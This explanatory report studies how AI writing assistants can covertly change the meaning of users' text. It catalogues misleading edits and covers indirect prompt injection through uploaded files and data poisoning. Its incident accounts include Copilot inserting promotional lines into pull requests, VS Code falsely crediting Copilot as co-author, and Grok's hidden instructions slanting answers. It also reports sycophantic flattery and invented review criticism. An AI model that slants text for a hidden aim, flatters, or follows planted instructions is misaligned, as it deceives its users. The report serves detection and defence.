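# Detecting covertly manipulated suggestions from AI writing assistants

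## When is an AI suggestion a covert manipulation?

An AI writing assistant completes, edits, rewrites or comments on a person's text. Most current assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. People use assistants for emails, reports, essays and scientific papers, and the help is usually harmless. Sometimes, though, an assistant makes the text read better but changes its meaning to something the author did not intend.

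In an invented example, a council officer writes, "Residents who uses the new cycle lane was more likely to report good health," asks an assistant to check the grammar, and gets back, "The new cycle lane has improved residents' health." The assistant has corrected the grammar, but it has also turned a pattern in survey answers into a causal claim, when the pattern may exist because healthy people cycle more.

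The draft is the officer's text before the assistant worked on it, and the revision is the text afterwards. A suggestion is any single change or piece of advice the assistant offers, whether or not the author accepts it. A meaning change is a difference between draft and revision that would lead a careful reader to a different conclusion. The cycle-lane sentence clearly contains one. Whether it is also a manipulation depends on why it happened, which a reader cannot tell from the two versions of the sentence alone.

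### How a language model edits

A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each according to what its training makes likely after all the text so far. In the simplest setup, a model correcting a paragraph takes in the draft and the request, then generates the whole paragraph again. This includes the words that look untouched, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that they stay the same. A figure, a name or a "may" can therefore change even though nobody asked for it.

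The alternative is local replacement, in which the model outputs only a list of changes, such as "was" to "were" in the second line, and ordinary software applies them to the stored draft. A replacement can still mislead, but the rest of the text stays the same. Writers cannot always tell from the screen which method a product uses, because software can also regenerate a passage, compare it with the draft and show the differences as tracked changes.

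*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) distinguishes minimal-edit correction, which repairs errors and keeps the author's phrasing, from fluency correction, which permits extensive rewording. Earlier grammar tools often chose from a fixed set of small edits, which limited how much they could change. When asked only to fix grammar and spelling, current models also swap synonyms and rephrase correct clauses. With this request, only 45% of the changes made by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, matched the reference corrections in the benchmark's development set, which researchers use to compare prompts before the final test. Telling the model to make minimal edits and not paraphrase raised that to 56%, but the share of real errors it corrected fell from 47% to 28%. Many of the surplus changes were probably harmless, since a synonym can be unnecessary without being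 misleading, but each additional change is another chance to alter the meaning.

Better instructions and filters help. Karpo and Chernodub used a more detailed prompt to bring Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro almost level with the best single model trained specially for the task. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, generate several corrections of the same text and keep only the edits that recur often enough. Tools for targeted editing are a less certain remedy. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave four models tools to read files, write files and run code, which could have let them edit documents without regenerating them in full. The models relied more on writing files than on running code, and after 20 editing tasks they had damaged the documents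 somewhat more than without the tools. The setup was basic, and a better-designed system might do better.

### Four kinds of help

Assistants give four kinds of help, and each leaves different evidence behind.

- **Autocomplete** offers the next words while the author types.
- **Local edits** change a word or phrase inside an existing sentence, as spelling, grammar and style checkers do.
- **Full rewrites** replace a passage or a whole document.
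- **Revision advice** tells the author what to change and leaves the rewriting for later.

*TreeWriter* (2026), a paper on a tool for long documents, makes a similar distinction between "inline editors", which suggest edits or continuations in the text itself, and tools that help with planning, structure and ideas.

Local edits and rewrites start from words the author has already written, so they can be compared with the original. Autocomplete often has no original to compare against, because it may finish a sentence before the author has decided how to end it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes autocomplete as a subtle form of agenda-setting, which can affect what people write about as well as how they phrase it. In the experiments reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, deliberately biased autocomplete also shifted the opinions that writers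 gave in a survey afterwards.

Revision advice is the hardest kind of suggestion to trace. Suppose an assistant advises a student to cut a paragraph on a drug's side effects because it "interrupts the flow", and the student cuts it. Comparing the two versions shows only that the student deleted the paragraph, and the advice may be in a chat that nobody saved. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, tested a tool that let people ignore a suggestion, use it as inspiration or have the assistant apply it to the document. Only the last option produces a change that a log could attribute to the assistant.

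### Three conditions

A suggestion is a covert manipulation when all of the following hold:

1. The meaning or the advice is slanted.
2. The slant serves an aim that is not the author's.
3. Nobody tells the author.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally steers another person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to AI, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user.

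Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points to nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which most people would call manipulative even though the target can hardly miss them. This is a good objection to a general theory that requires manipulation to be hidden, but it matters less here because an author can see open pressure from an assistant without any special check.

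The encyclopedia distinguishes hidden influence from hidden intent. A tracked change shows the author the new words but not that a sponsor wanted them, so an edit can be in plain view and still meet the third condition. The encyclopedia also notes that exaggerating an option's merits probably works best on someone who believes the advice is objective, and a grammar check encourages that belief.

A suggestion can meet all three conditions without causing harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort notions of AI manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and note that some apparent manipulation may benefit its target. If an operator secretly set an assistant to soften every health claim, its suggestions would meet the conditions even if the softened claims were more accurate, and the author would still be putting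 their name to text shaped by someone else's editorial policy.

It is harder to decide whether manipulation requires intent. Suppose a company trains an assistant to increase subscription renewals, and the training rewards inflated praise for weak drafts. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, this is probably not manipulation, because no one at the company chose to mislead the author. It still meets the three conditions, because the praise misleads the author, it serves the company's aim, and the author does not know this. The broader definition suits people who check text, since they need to know whose interest a suggestion serves and can rarely find out what anyone intended.

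### Borderline cases

*Honest error* fails the second condition. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave several models student essays, a human expert's feedback and various editing instructions. One student had argued that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". A Claude Haiku model, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", dropped "perhaps" and added a condition about introducing the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the student's comparison, but there is no sign that anyone intended it to.

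*Unintended bias* is an error with a consistent direction. In the same study, models from three companies pushed the essays toward a shared style and content, whereas the students' own revisions went in many directions. A consistent direction alone is weak evidence of a hidden aim, because common patterns in training data and training methods can also produce it.

*Flattery*, which researchers call sycophancy, often starts in training, because developers train models on people's ratings of their answers and people tend to like agreement. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) cites a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew after the model endorsed clearly harmful ideas. Telling an author that a weak argument is strong is always bad advice, but it becomes covert manipulation when it serves someone's undisclosed aim, such as keeping a customer.

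*Requested persuasion* does not meet the second and third conditions. An author who asks for a more forceful opinion piece wants the slant and knows about it. Readers may have grounds to complain, but their complaint is against the author. However, if the assistant also adds a recommendation for a particular brand on that brand's behalf and does not disclose this, the recommendation is a covert manipulation, even though the rest of the job is legitimate.

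These distinctions will not settle every case. Srivastav and colleagues point out that the boundary between helpful persuasion, suitable personalisation and covert manipulation often depends on the user, the subject and the conversation history.

### What a checker can establish

Readers can identify a change in meaning by comparing two texts. One useful test is entailment, where the truth of one statement guarantees the truth of another. The officer's survey finding could be true and the claim about improved health false, so the draft does not entail the revision. Two people may disagree about a faint shift of emphasis, but they need only the two texts to judge it.

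The text of a suggestion does not reveal the aim behind it, because a garbled regeneration, a habit from training and a paid instruction could all produce the same sentence about the cycle lane. To connect that sentence with someone's aim, an investigator would need the operator's hidden instructions, training records, a contract, or a pattern across many comparable drafts. Intent is no easier to find in the model itself. Carroll and colleagues treat a system as intending a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Proposed tests for this require knowing what the system expects its actions to cause and how it values the results, and neither is readily accessible in language models.

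In laboratory studies, researchers avoid this difficulty by creating the manipulation themselves. Srivastav and colleagues set up models to slant their answers under chosen conditions, so they knew which answers should be slanted. A writer who is suspicious of a paragraph doesn't know whether the assistant was set up to slant it.

The officer should restore the sentence's original meaning without waiting to learn why the suggestion changed it. If the council publishes the changed sentence, residents will read that the lane improved health, and the officer will have to defend a claim the survey cannot support. The cause matters for deciding whether to keep using the assistant and whom to warn about it.

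### Who can see what

The author is best placed to check a suggestion, because they can compare the draft, the revision and the request. The request shows which changes the author authorised. "Check the grammar" doesn't authorise a bolder conclusion, though "make this more persuasive" might. The author also knows what the draft was supposed to mean, even where it was badly worded. They have less of an advantage if they have overwritten the draft or closed the chat.

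An editor may not have the request or the original text. A colleague might pass on a document with tracked changes but without the request, or send only a clean revision and mention that an assistant "tidied it up". An editor with both versions can find a change in meaning but may have to ask whether the author wanted it. If the editor has only the revision, they can check its claims against sources and question the author.

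A reader sees only the final text. Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) note in *Making Revisions Understandable* that revisions preserve traces of an author's decisions that final drafts lack. In one of their examples, someone inserts "in 1949" into a sentence about a woman's death from an illness. Both versions are good English. A reader of the second can look up the date but can't tell that it was added later or who added it.

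The operator's instructions to the assistant are normally out of sight for all three.

### Measuring a checker

A checker can be a person, a program or another AI model. Four measures help describe how well it works. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. The miss rate is the share of manipulated or faulty items it fails to flag. Prevalence is the share of all items that are manipulated. Precision is the share of flagged items that are manipulated.

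Precision depends on the other three. With prevalence *p*, miss rate *m* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + *f*(1 − *p*)]

The top line counts correct flags, and the bottom line counts all flags. In Srivastav and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 10% of clean answers and missed 12% of manipulated ones, on average, when the researchers told it which kind of manipulation to look for. If those rates stayed the same, precision would fall as manipulation became rarer:

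| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

If 1% of suggestions were manipulated, a batch of 1,000 would contain 10 manipulated ones. The checker would catch about 9 of them and raise 99 false alarms. Searching for meaning changes of any origin is more promising, because honest errors and unintended bias would also count. Such changes are more common than manipulation alone, so at the same error rates, a larger share of the flags would be worth an editor's time.

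## What forms can a misleading change take?

Researchers who study revision have sorted edits into types for decades, mostly to understand writers and to teach them. In "Analyzing Revision" (1981), Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte separated surface changes, which neither add nor remove information, from changes to meaning. For example, correcting "recieve" is a surface change, while adding a paragraph of new evidence changes the meaning. Many later schemes keep this division.

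### How researchers label edits

Lan and colleagues compare 24 schemes for labelling edits. Researchers typically split two versions of a text into sentences, match each old sentence with its new counterpart, mark the words that differ and label each edit with the writer's purpose. A simplified scheme has two labels for surface changes, fluency (grammar and spelling) and formatting. Its three labels for changes of meaning are elaboration (adding information), verification (correcting facts or adding citations) and simplification (removing redundancy or complexity).

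These labels describe what an edit is for, so they are poor at catching an edit that does something else. Adding a citation to a nonexistent study looks like verification, and deleting a warning looks like simplification. Some schemes for Wikipedia edits have a label for vandalism, but covert manipulation looks like an improvement.

Researchers commonly assume that each edit has a single intention, as in Lan and colleagues' basic definition, but the council officer's assistant corrected the grammar and added a causal claim in the same sentence. They also tend to model edits in isolation, although several small edits can mislead in combination.

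*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a paper on programs that predict paper acceptance, gives a definition closer to what a checker needs. The researchers wanted a model to polish papers without changing their content, so they kept only "presentation-only" edits. These edits had to preserve the strength and scope of the claims, so they could not add, remove or change a hedge, or present an aim as an achievement. They also had to leave numbers, citations and attributions unchanged, and could not add or remove evidence or bring in material from another paragraph.

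Most misleading changes break at least one of these rules. Changes of emphasis are the main exception, because a writer can reorder a sentence or choose a more loaded verb without changing any claims.

### A catalogue of misleading changes

Srivastav and colleagues sort hidden intentions into ten categories, but a checker can usually see only the text. The forms below therefore describe how the text changes, whatever the motive. The before-and-after pairs come from an invented report on the cycle lane.

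*Certainty* rises when a hedge disappears.

> "Traffic may have fallen since the lane opened." → "Traffic has fallen since the lane opened."

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists wording that signals doubt: hedges such as "may" and "could", verbs such as "suggest" and "appear", and attributions such as "according to". In one example, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. A small model's paraphrase stated the disease as the cause, which could lead a doctor to treat it too early. Stronger verbs also make findings sound more certain. When asked to rewrite findings as news, some models wrote that scientists had "discovered" a result. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

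Certainty can also fall.

> "The counts show that traffic fell." → "The counts alone do not establish that traffic fell."

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked whether AI rewrites of research papers kept, strengthened, weakened, retracted or dropped each claim, or limited it to the tested settings. When asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analysed results. When asked only for polishing, the models added no more unsupported qualifications than the originals contained.

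Lowering the certainty of a claim is sometimes justified. Two doctoral students compared GPT-6-astra's rewrites with the full papers and found that its retractions mostly corrected overstatements, but most of the extra qualifications they checked gave a careful reader nothing useful. A phrase such as "does not establish" is a reason to check the evidence, which may support the new wording.

*Scope* widens when a statement about some people or cases becomes a statement about all of them.

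> "Most of the 212 residents who answered our survey support the lane." → "Residents support the lane."

The signs of an overgeneralized claim are missing numbers, missing words such as "most" or "some", and a change from past to present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for these changes in chatbots' summaries of research, and also for descriptions turned into recommendations. In one summary, LLaMA 3.3 called the diabetes drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original said that two weekly doses had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. The summary's claim omitted the doses, the placebo comparison, the time limit and the body mass result.

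Changing the tense of a research conclusion can change how widely readers think it applies. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed research conclusions to 432 people and two chatbots and asked how widely each conclusion applied. Past-tense versions scored about a third of a point lower on a five-point scale than plain present-tense statements such as "statins reduce the risk". Psychologists and biomedical researchers also read the present-tense statements more narrowly than laypeople did. An expert author could therefore accept a suggestion that seems harmless to them but misleads their readers.

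*Correlation turns into cause* when a verb claims more than the study measured.

> "Shops near cycle lanes had higher takings." → "Cycle lanes boost shops' takings."

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) gives "linked to", "could predict", "more likely" and "suggestive of" as typical wording for a correlation. A checker should pause when a suggestion replaces such a phrase with causal wording such as "boosts", "reduces", "leads to" or "because". Intermediate claims are harder to check, and the models tested in that work had the most trouble when one text made a direct causal claim and the other an indirect one.

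One rewrite can combine several forms, some of which strengthen a claim while others weaken it. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, describe a study which found that fathers' conversations about weight were correlated with dieting among adolescents. A report for the public changed fathers to parents and adolescents to kids, and suggested that talking to kids about their weight "could" cause eating disorders. The report widened the scope and turned a correlation into a causal claim, but expressed less certainty. A checker reassured by "could" might miss the new causal claim.

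*A number, unit or comparison* can change even when the digits stay the same.

> "Cycling's share of trips rose by 2 percentage points, from 4% to 6%." → "Cycling's share of trips rose by 2%."

Changing "rose by 2 percentage points" to "rose by 2%" keeps the number but makes the claim wrong, because a rise from 4% to 6% is an increase of half. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting errors in research papers, including altered figures and comparisons. One error changed "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". Checkers should look at every figure, at words such as "per", "points" and "than", and at comparisons that have lost their second half, as when "faster than in the same month last year" becomes "faster".

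*A condition or exception* often disappears when an assistant shortens a rule.

> "Residents may park in the lane after 7 p.m., except on match days." → "Residents may park in the lane after 7 p.m."

The words to look for in the draft are "if", "unless", "except", "only" and "up to". *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a paper on simplified legal text, gives the example of an insurance clause that loses its maximum coverage amount. The paper also treats alternating between "automobile" and "vehicle" in the simplified version as an error, since a reader could think the words mean different things. Most of the paper's annotators were reluctant to call any two legal sentences equivalent, so the researchers softened the wording of their rating scale.

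*A claim credited to a different source* gives readers a different reason to believe it.

> "The contractor expects the surface to last 20 years." → "Council engineers expect the surface to last 20 years."

A change can leave a forecast intact but make it seem to come from someone with nothing to sell. Changed names are the obvious sign, while changed pronouns are easier to miss, as when "they found" becomes "we found". In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted citation errors of increasing severity in research papers. The mildest slightly misquoted a value, a more serious kind misdescribed the cited paper's method, and the worst reversed its conclusion. In the last case the reference is real, so a search will find it, and only someone who reads the cited paper will notice the error.

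*A new claim or citation* can look like a favour to the author.

> "The lane cost £1.2 million." → "The lane cost £1.2 million, in line with similar schemes (Harlow, 2023)."

Unfamiliar names and years deserve attention, as do phrases such as "research shows" and "in line with". The author needs to check that Harlow's study exists and covers similar schemes. The officer never compared costs, so the new claim needs support even if the reference is genuine.

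*A deleted limitation* leaves a true sentence behind.

> "Collisions fell by a third, although the count covers only three months." → "Collisions fell by a third."

A misleading change can remove the conditions under which a claim applies, or the limitations that affect how far readers should trust it. Words in the draft such as "although", "however" and "we did not measure" are clues to what was removed, but someone with only the revision can't see them.

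*Emphasis or loaded wording* can change a reader's impression and leave every fact intact.

> "Forty of the 212 respondents opposed the lane." → "Only 40 of the 212 respondents opposed the lane."

"As many as 40" would have the opposite effect. Replacing "said" with "admitted" or "claimed" also implies a judgement of the speaker. Readers tend to give the most weight to the last item in a sentence. Wührl and colleagues measured a related quality, sensationalism, by showing people four findings and asking which was the most sensational and which the least. A checker can similarly compare both versions side by side, since loaded wording is easier to recognise next to a plainer alternative.

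### Three small edits that reverse a conclusion

Small edits can do together what none of them does alone. Abdulhai and colleagues found large shifts in meaning across whole essays even when they had asked GPT-5-mini for minimal edits. The next example is invented. A manager writes:

> For six months, 8 of our 20 clinics used the new booking system. Average waits there fell from 30 to 24 minutes, while waits at the other 12 fell from 30 to 20. Although 72% of patients surveyed preferred the new system, missed appointments rose from 5% to 9% at the 8 clinics using it and stayed at 5% elsewhere.

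A reader would probably conclude that the new system had not helped. Waits fell further at the clinics without it, and missed appointments nearly doubled at the clinics that used it. An assistant then suggests three edits, each with a reason:

1. Cut the waits at the other 12 clinics, to keep the focus on the trial.
2. Replace the detailed figures for missed appointments with "ended below 10%", which is easier to take in.
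3. Put the patients' preference last, for a stronger ending.

With only the first edit, readers would still see missed appointments climb from 5% to 9%. With only the second, they would still see that waits fell further elsewhere. The third on its own removes no information. The manager accepts all three:

> For six months, 8 of our 20 clinics used the new booking system. Average waits there fell from 30 to 24 minutes. By the end, patients at those clinics missed fewer than 10% of appointments, and 72% of patients surveyed preferred the new system.

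The system now looks like a success, and a board that read this version would probably extend it to the remaining clinics.

Every statement in the revision is true and follows from the draft, so a checker who asked only whether the draft supports the revision would find nothing wrong. The checker would find the missing comparison and starting figure by also asking whether the revision still supports everything in the draft. Under the simplified labelling scheme, the first two edits could pass as simplification and the third as fluency.

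### Revision advice

The assistant could have brought about the same text without making any edits itself, by advising the manager to leave out the other clinics, round the number of missed appointments and finish with the patients' views. A diff would not have revealed that advice, as with the student's deleted paragraph on side effects.

Advice can steer an author through what it recommends they do with their material:

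- **Cut:** "The winter figures distract from your main point."
- **Cite:** "Readers will expect a reference to Harlow's study."
- **Stress:** "Open with the fall in collisions."
- **Move:** "The note about the three-month count belongs in an appendix."

Any of these could be good advice. There is no altered sentence to check, so the author has to check the reason given for the advice. Do the winter figures distract, or are they the only ones that show a rise in traffic? Does Harlow's study represent the field, or does it support one side of a dispute? The author should also ask what readers would no longer learn, or would learn too late, if the advice were followed.

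Sometimes the reason given for a change is false. Alharbi had two older open models review 165 submissions to a machine-learning conference, and half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models never received. An author could waste time on such criticism or remove a sound figure because of it. The models' praise was also unreliable. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the models, working from the text alone, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2.

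A model can retract a text's claims when it revises the text to answer criticism. Liao and colleagues had models write a peer review of a paragraph and then revise the paragraph to address the review, without adding new results. After one round, GPT-6-astra had retracted 25% of the original claims, compared with 0.2% when it only polished the text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 retracted about 1% after reviewing, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

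AI reviewers gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, but human readers in a small study found such rewrites harder to read. An author who takes advice from one model and asks another to grade the result could see the score improve while the text becomes harder for people to read.

### Which forms are easiest to catch?

A diff marks every changed word, so it shows all nine forms of altered text. The forms differ in how likely a checker is to recognise the change as important and in how much work it takes to compare the new wording with a source. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to detect. This order is a judgement based on both factors, and a particular case may fall elsewhere.

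| Form | How it looks in a diff | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Number, unit or comparison altered | A short but distinct change | Look up the figure |
| Claim credited to a different source | A changed name or pronoun | Open the original source |
| New claim or citation added | A block of new words | Find the source and read the relevant part |
| Condition or exception removed | A deletion that resembles tidying | Reread the rule or contract |
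| Scope widened | A missing number or a new tense | Compare with the people or cases in the study |
| Correlation turned into cause | A changed verb | Find out how the study worked |
| Certainty raised or lowered | One or two small words | Judge the strength of the evidence |
| Limitation deleted | A deletion that resembles tidying | Look for limits in the draft and the source, because the remaining claim is true |
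| Emphasis or wording changed | A matter of style | Compare both versions, since the facts will all check out |
| Misleading revision advice | No mark that identifies the assistant | Read the saved chat, if there is one |

An experiment by Zubeldia and colleagues supports placing figures above citations. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and asked AI systems to review them. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 18% of the citation errors. Many numerical errors contradict something else in the same paper, but finding a citation error may require opening another document. A system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers found 47% of the citation errors.

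The difference was smaller in machine-learning papers, where several systems found nearly 60% of the citation errors, probably because the models had better knowledge of that literature. The researchers also set the severity of each error type separately, so some of the gap may exist because the citation errors were harder to find.

For the changes further down the table, people often disagree about whether anything has changed. Wührl and colleagues recruited annotators with a degree in the relevant field or a closely related one. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.21 on whether a finding was causal and 0.20 on which of two findings was more general. Belem and colleagues' annotators had similar trouble deciding which of two texts sounded more certain. An editor who suspects one of these changes should show the author both versions and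 ask which one the evidence supports.

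## Who could make an assistant mislead its users, and has it happened?

An assistant can make any of the misleading changes in the catalogue by accident. To cause one deliberately, someone has to influence the model, the software around it or the material it reads.

### Four points of access

| Who | Access they need | Possible aims | Possible traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that trains the model | The training data, the ratings used in training and the finished model | Promoting its own products, protecting its owner, favouring a political position | Training records inside the company; answers that change while the standing instructions stay the same |
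| The company that builds the writing product | The standing instructions and the software that handles the model's output | Advertising, keeping subscribers, imposing an editorial line | Old versions of the instructions; the same phrase in many customers' texts |
| Someone who tampers with training data | A way to add text to the sources that developers collect | Favouring a brand or cause, damaging a rival | The planted text, if the developer kept the data and knows what to look for |
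| Someone who hides instructions in a document | A file, web page or link that the assistant will read | Promotion, a kinder review, a citation | The instruction itself, for as long as the file or page exists |

The company that trains a model has the most access to it and can leave the least visible evidence of manipulation. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and outsiders can't simply read a preference for a brand or a politician from those numbers. They have to infer it from the model's behaviour, which is harder if the slant appears only on one topic.

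A company that builds a product on someone else's model can still control what the model does. It writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's request. in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (2026), a Greek news article, explains that users normally can't see these instructions, that they take priority over the user's own, and that companies can change them without expensive training. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, got popular chatbots to reveal their system prompts, which ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words. Most of the rules concerned the chatbot's personality or company policy. One told OpenAI's coding tool Codex not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were relevant. A sentence favouring a sponsor would be easy to overlook in a text of that length.

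The same company also controls ordinary software that can add text after the model finishes. A writer who finds unexpected words in a document can't tell whether they came from the model or from a fixed template.

Tampering with training data is a less certain method. An outsider could publish text and hope that developers collect it, but could not control whether they keep it or what the model learns from it. An investigator who later noticed a slant would struggle to tell whether it came from planted text, the developer's own choices, or common patterns in the data. Nobody has publicly linked any of the incidents below to tampered data.

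Hiding instructions in a document takes the least access. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that many services join the standing instructions, the user's request and the uploaded file into one text without clear boundaries. The model may then treat a sentence in the file as part of the request. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If the council officer uploaded a contractor's brochure and asked for a paragraph about road surfaces, an instruction in the brochure could affect that paragraph. The contractor would need no access to the officer's account or draft.

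### The GitHub Copilot case

Developers use GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site that hosts software projects, to propose changes through pull requests, each with a written description of the change for colleagues to read. Until March 2026, when someone asked GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, to alter a pull request, it opened a new one on top of the old. On 24 March, GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* announced that Copilot could now work on the existing one directly.

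Six days later, Zach Manson, a developer in Melbourne, published a screenshot of one of his team's pull requests. A colleague had asked Copilot to correct a typo. Copilot corrected it, but also added a line to the description inviting readers to start Copilot tasks "from anywhere on your macOS or Windows machine with Raycast". Raycast is an app for opening programs and searching files. According to TechSpot, Manson found the line when he reviewed his colleague's change.

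Other developers searched GitHub for the same wording and found it in more than 11,000 pull requests. The technology site Neowin, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Is Now Injecting Ads Into Pull Requests On GitHub*, examined the underlying text of affected descriptions and found a hidden marker just before the promotional line, labelling it as a Copilot tip. This suggested that Microsoft, not Raycast, had inserted the line. A Raycast employee said in pavo-etc's Hacker News thread *Copilot edited an ad into my PR* that the company had known nothing about it. Raycast also denied having a marketing partnership with Microsoft, as Herter (2026) reports in *More than 11,000 GitHub projects affected*. The line obviously benefited GitHub, which had released its own Copilot extension for Raycast the previous summer (GitHub, 2025).

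Some news reports gave a much larger figure, 1.5 million affected pull requests. That number came from a search for the hidden marker, so it included tips about other products, such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. A commenter in the Hacker News thread objected that Copilot had created these pull requests and that their users expected it to write the descriptions. Another commenter traced the tips back to May 2025, long before the feature that affected Manson.

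Neither figure shows how many people had their own writing altered. The search for the Raycast line would also have found descriptions that Copilot wrote from scratch, and it would have missed human-written descriptions that received a different tip. The true number could be well below 11,000.

GitHub removed the tips. Tim Rogers, from the Copilot team, wrote that they were meant to teach developers new ways to use the tool. He concluded that "this was the wrong judgement call", as quoted in heise's *Advertisement or tip?* Martin Woodward, a GitHub vice president, wrote on X that the tips had been acceptable in pull requests Copilot created but became "icky" once Copilot could edit anyone's.

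The next day Woodward sent news outlets a more formal statement, in which he blamed a "programming logic issue" for making a tip appear "in the wrong context" and said GitHub had no plans to include advertisements. Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) notes the change of tone and argues that GitHub must have known about a feature it could switch off entirely.

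The explanations are compatible. GitHub clearly chose to put tips in Copilot's own pull requests, and the new editing feature may have carried them into other people's by mistake. Outsiders can't confirm the second part without GitHub's internal records.

The line meets the three conditions for covert manipulation even if its placement was an accident. It promoted a product, it served GitHub's interests, and nobody told Manson or his colleague that a typo fix would include it. A colleague reading the description could have taken the recommendation as Manson's. But the manipulation was crude, since it did not change the description's other statements and many developers immediately recognised it as an advertisement.

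### A false co-author

Another Microsoft product soon made a less conspicuous change to users' text. When developers save a set of changes, they write a short message that becomes part of the project's permanent history. In March 2026, Microsoft added an optional setting to its code editor, VS Code, that inserted a line in these messages to name Copilot as co-author when AI had contributed. On 16 April it turned the setting on by default, without a release note.

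VS Code then credited Copilot with work that people had done alone, even when they had switched off the editor's AI features. Rudra (2026), in *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, explains that this was hard to catch because the editor added the co-author credit after the author had finished the commit message, so it never appeared in the window where they wrote it. One developer deleted a message that Copilot had drafted, wrote a new one and still found Copilot listed as co-author.

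Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, apologised and said there was "no ill intent", explaining that some customers wanted AI-written code labelled. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* reports that some users suspected Microsoft of wanting to inflate Copilot's usage figures, but the published accounts contain no evidence of that. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that Vasyura confirmed testers had found the bug before release. Its title comes from a developer who feared that the co-author line would make it look as if they had used an AI tool their employer hadn't approved.

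Unlike the Raycast line, this one made a false statement about the user's work. It resembles the catalogue's claim credited to a different source, but it came from a software setting rather than a language model's suggestion. Microsoft turned the setting off by default again and fixed the faulty detection.

### Chatbots whose answers changed

Changes to standing instructions have also slanted chatbots' answers. The best-documented examples involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Those changes affected Grok's answers, not users' own documents, but a similar instruction to a writing assistant could slant users' drafts.

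In early 2025, Grok was naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. xAI later admitted to a change in Grok's standing instructions that shielded both men from this criticism, and blamed a former OpenAI employee. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers stayed softer in April, although xAI said the instructions had not changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have trained the model further or adjusted its output another way. The softer answers would match the trace in the table for a slant introduced in training, but a routine model update might have had the same effect.

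On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company restored the earlier instructions, began publishing them, and promised stricter reviews of changes.

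Because xAI published Grok's instructions, reporters could see in July 2025 that new ones told it to assume viewpoints from the media were biased, and that it did not need to tell users so. Grok then gave antisemitic answers, including praise for Hitler. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* cautions that Grok's answers vary from one attempt to the next, which makes it hard to link any one answer to a particular instruction. xAI could also have made private changes at the same time. Even so, an instruction to slant answers without saying so is close to what the third condition describes.

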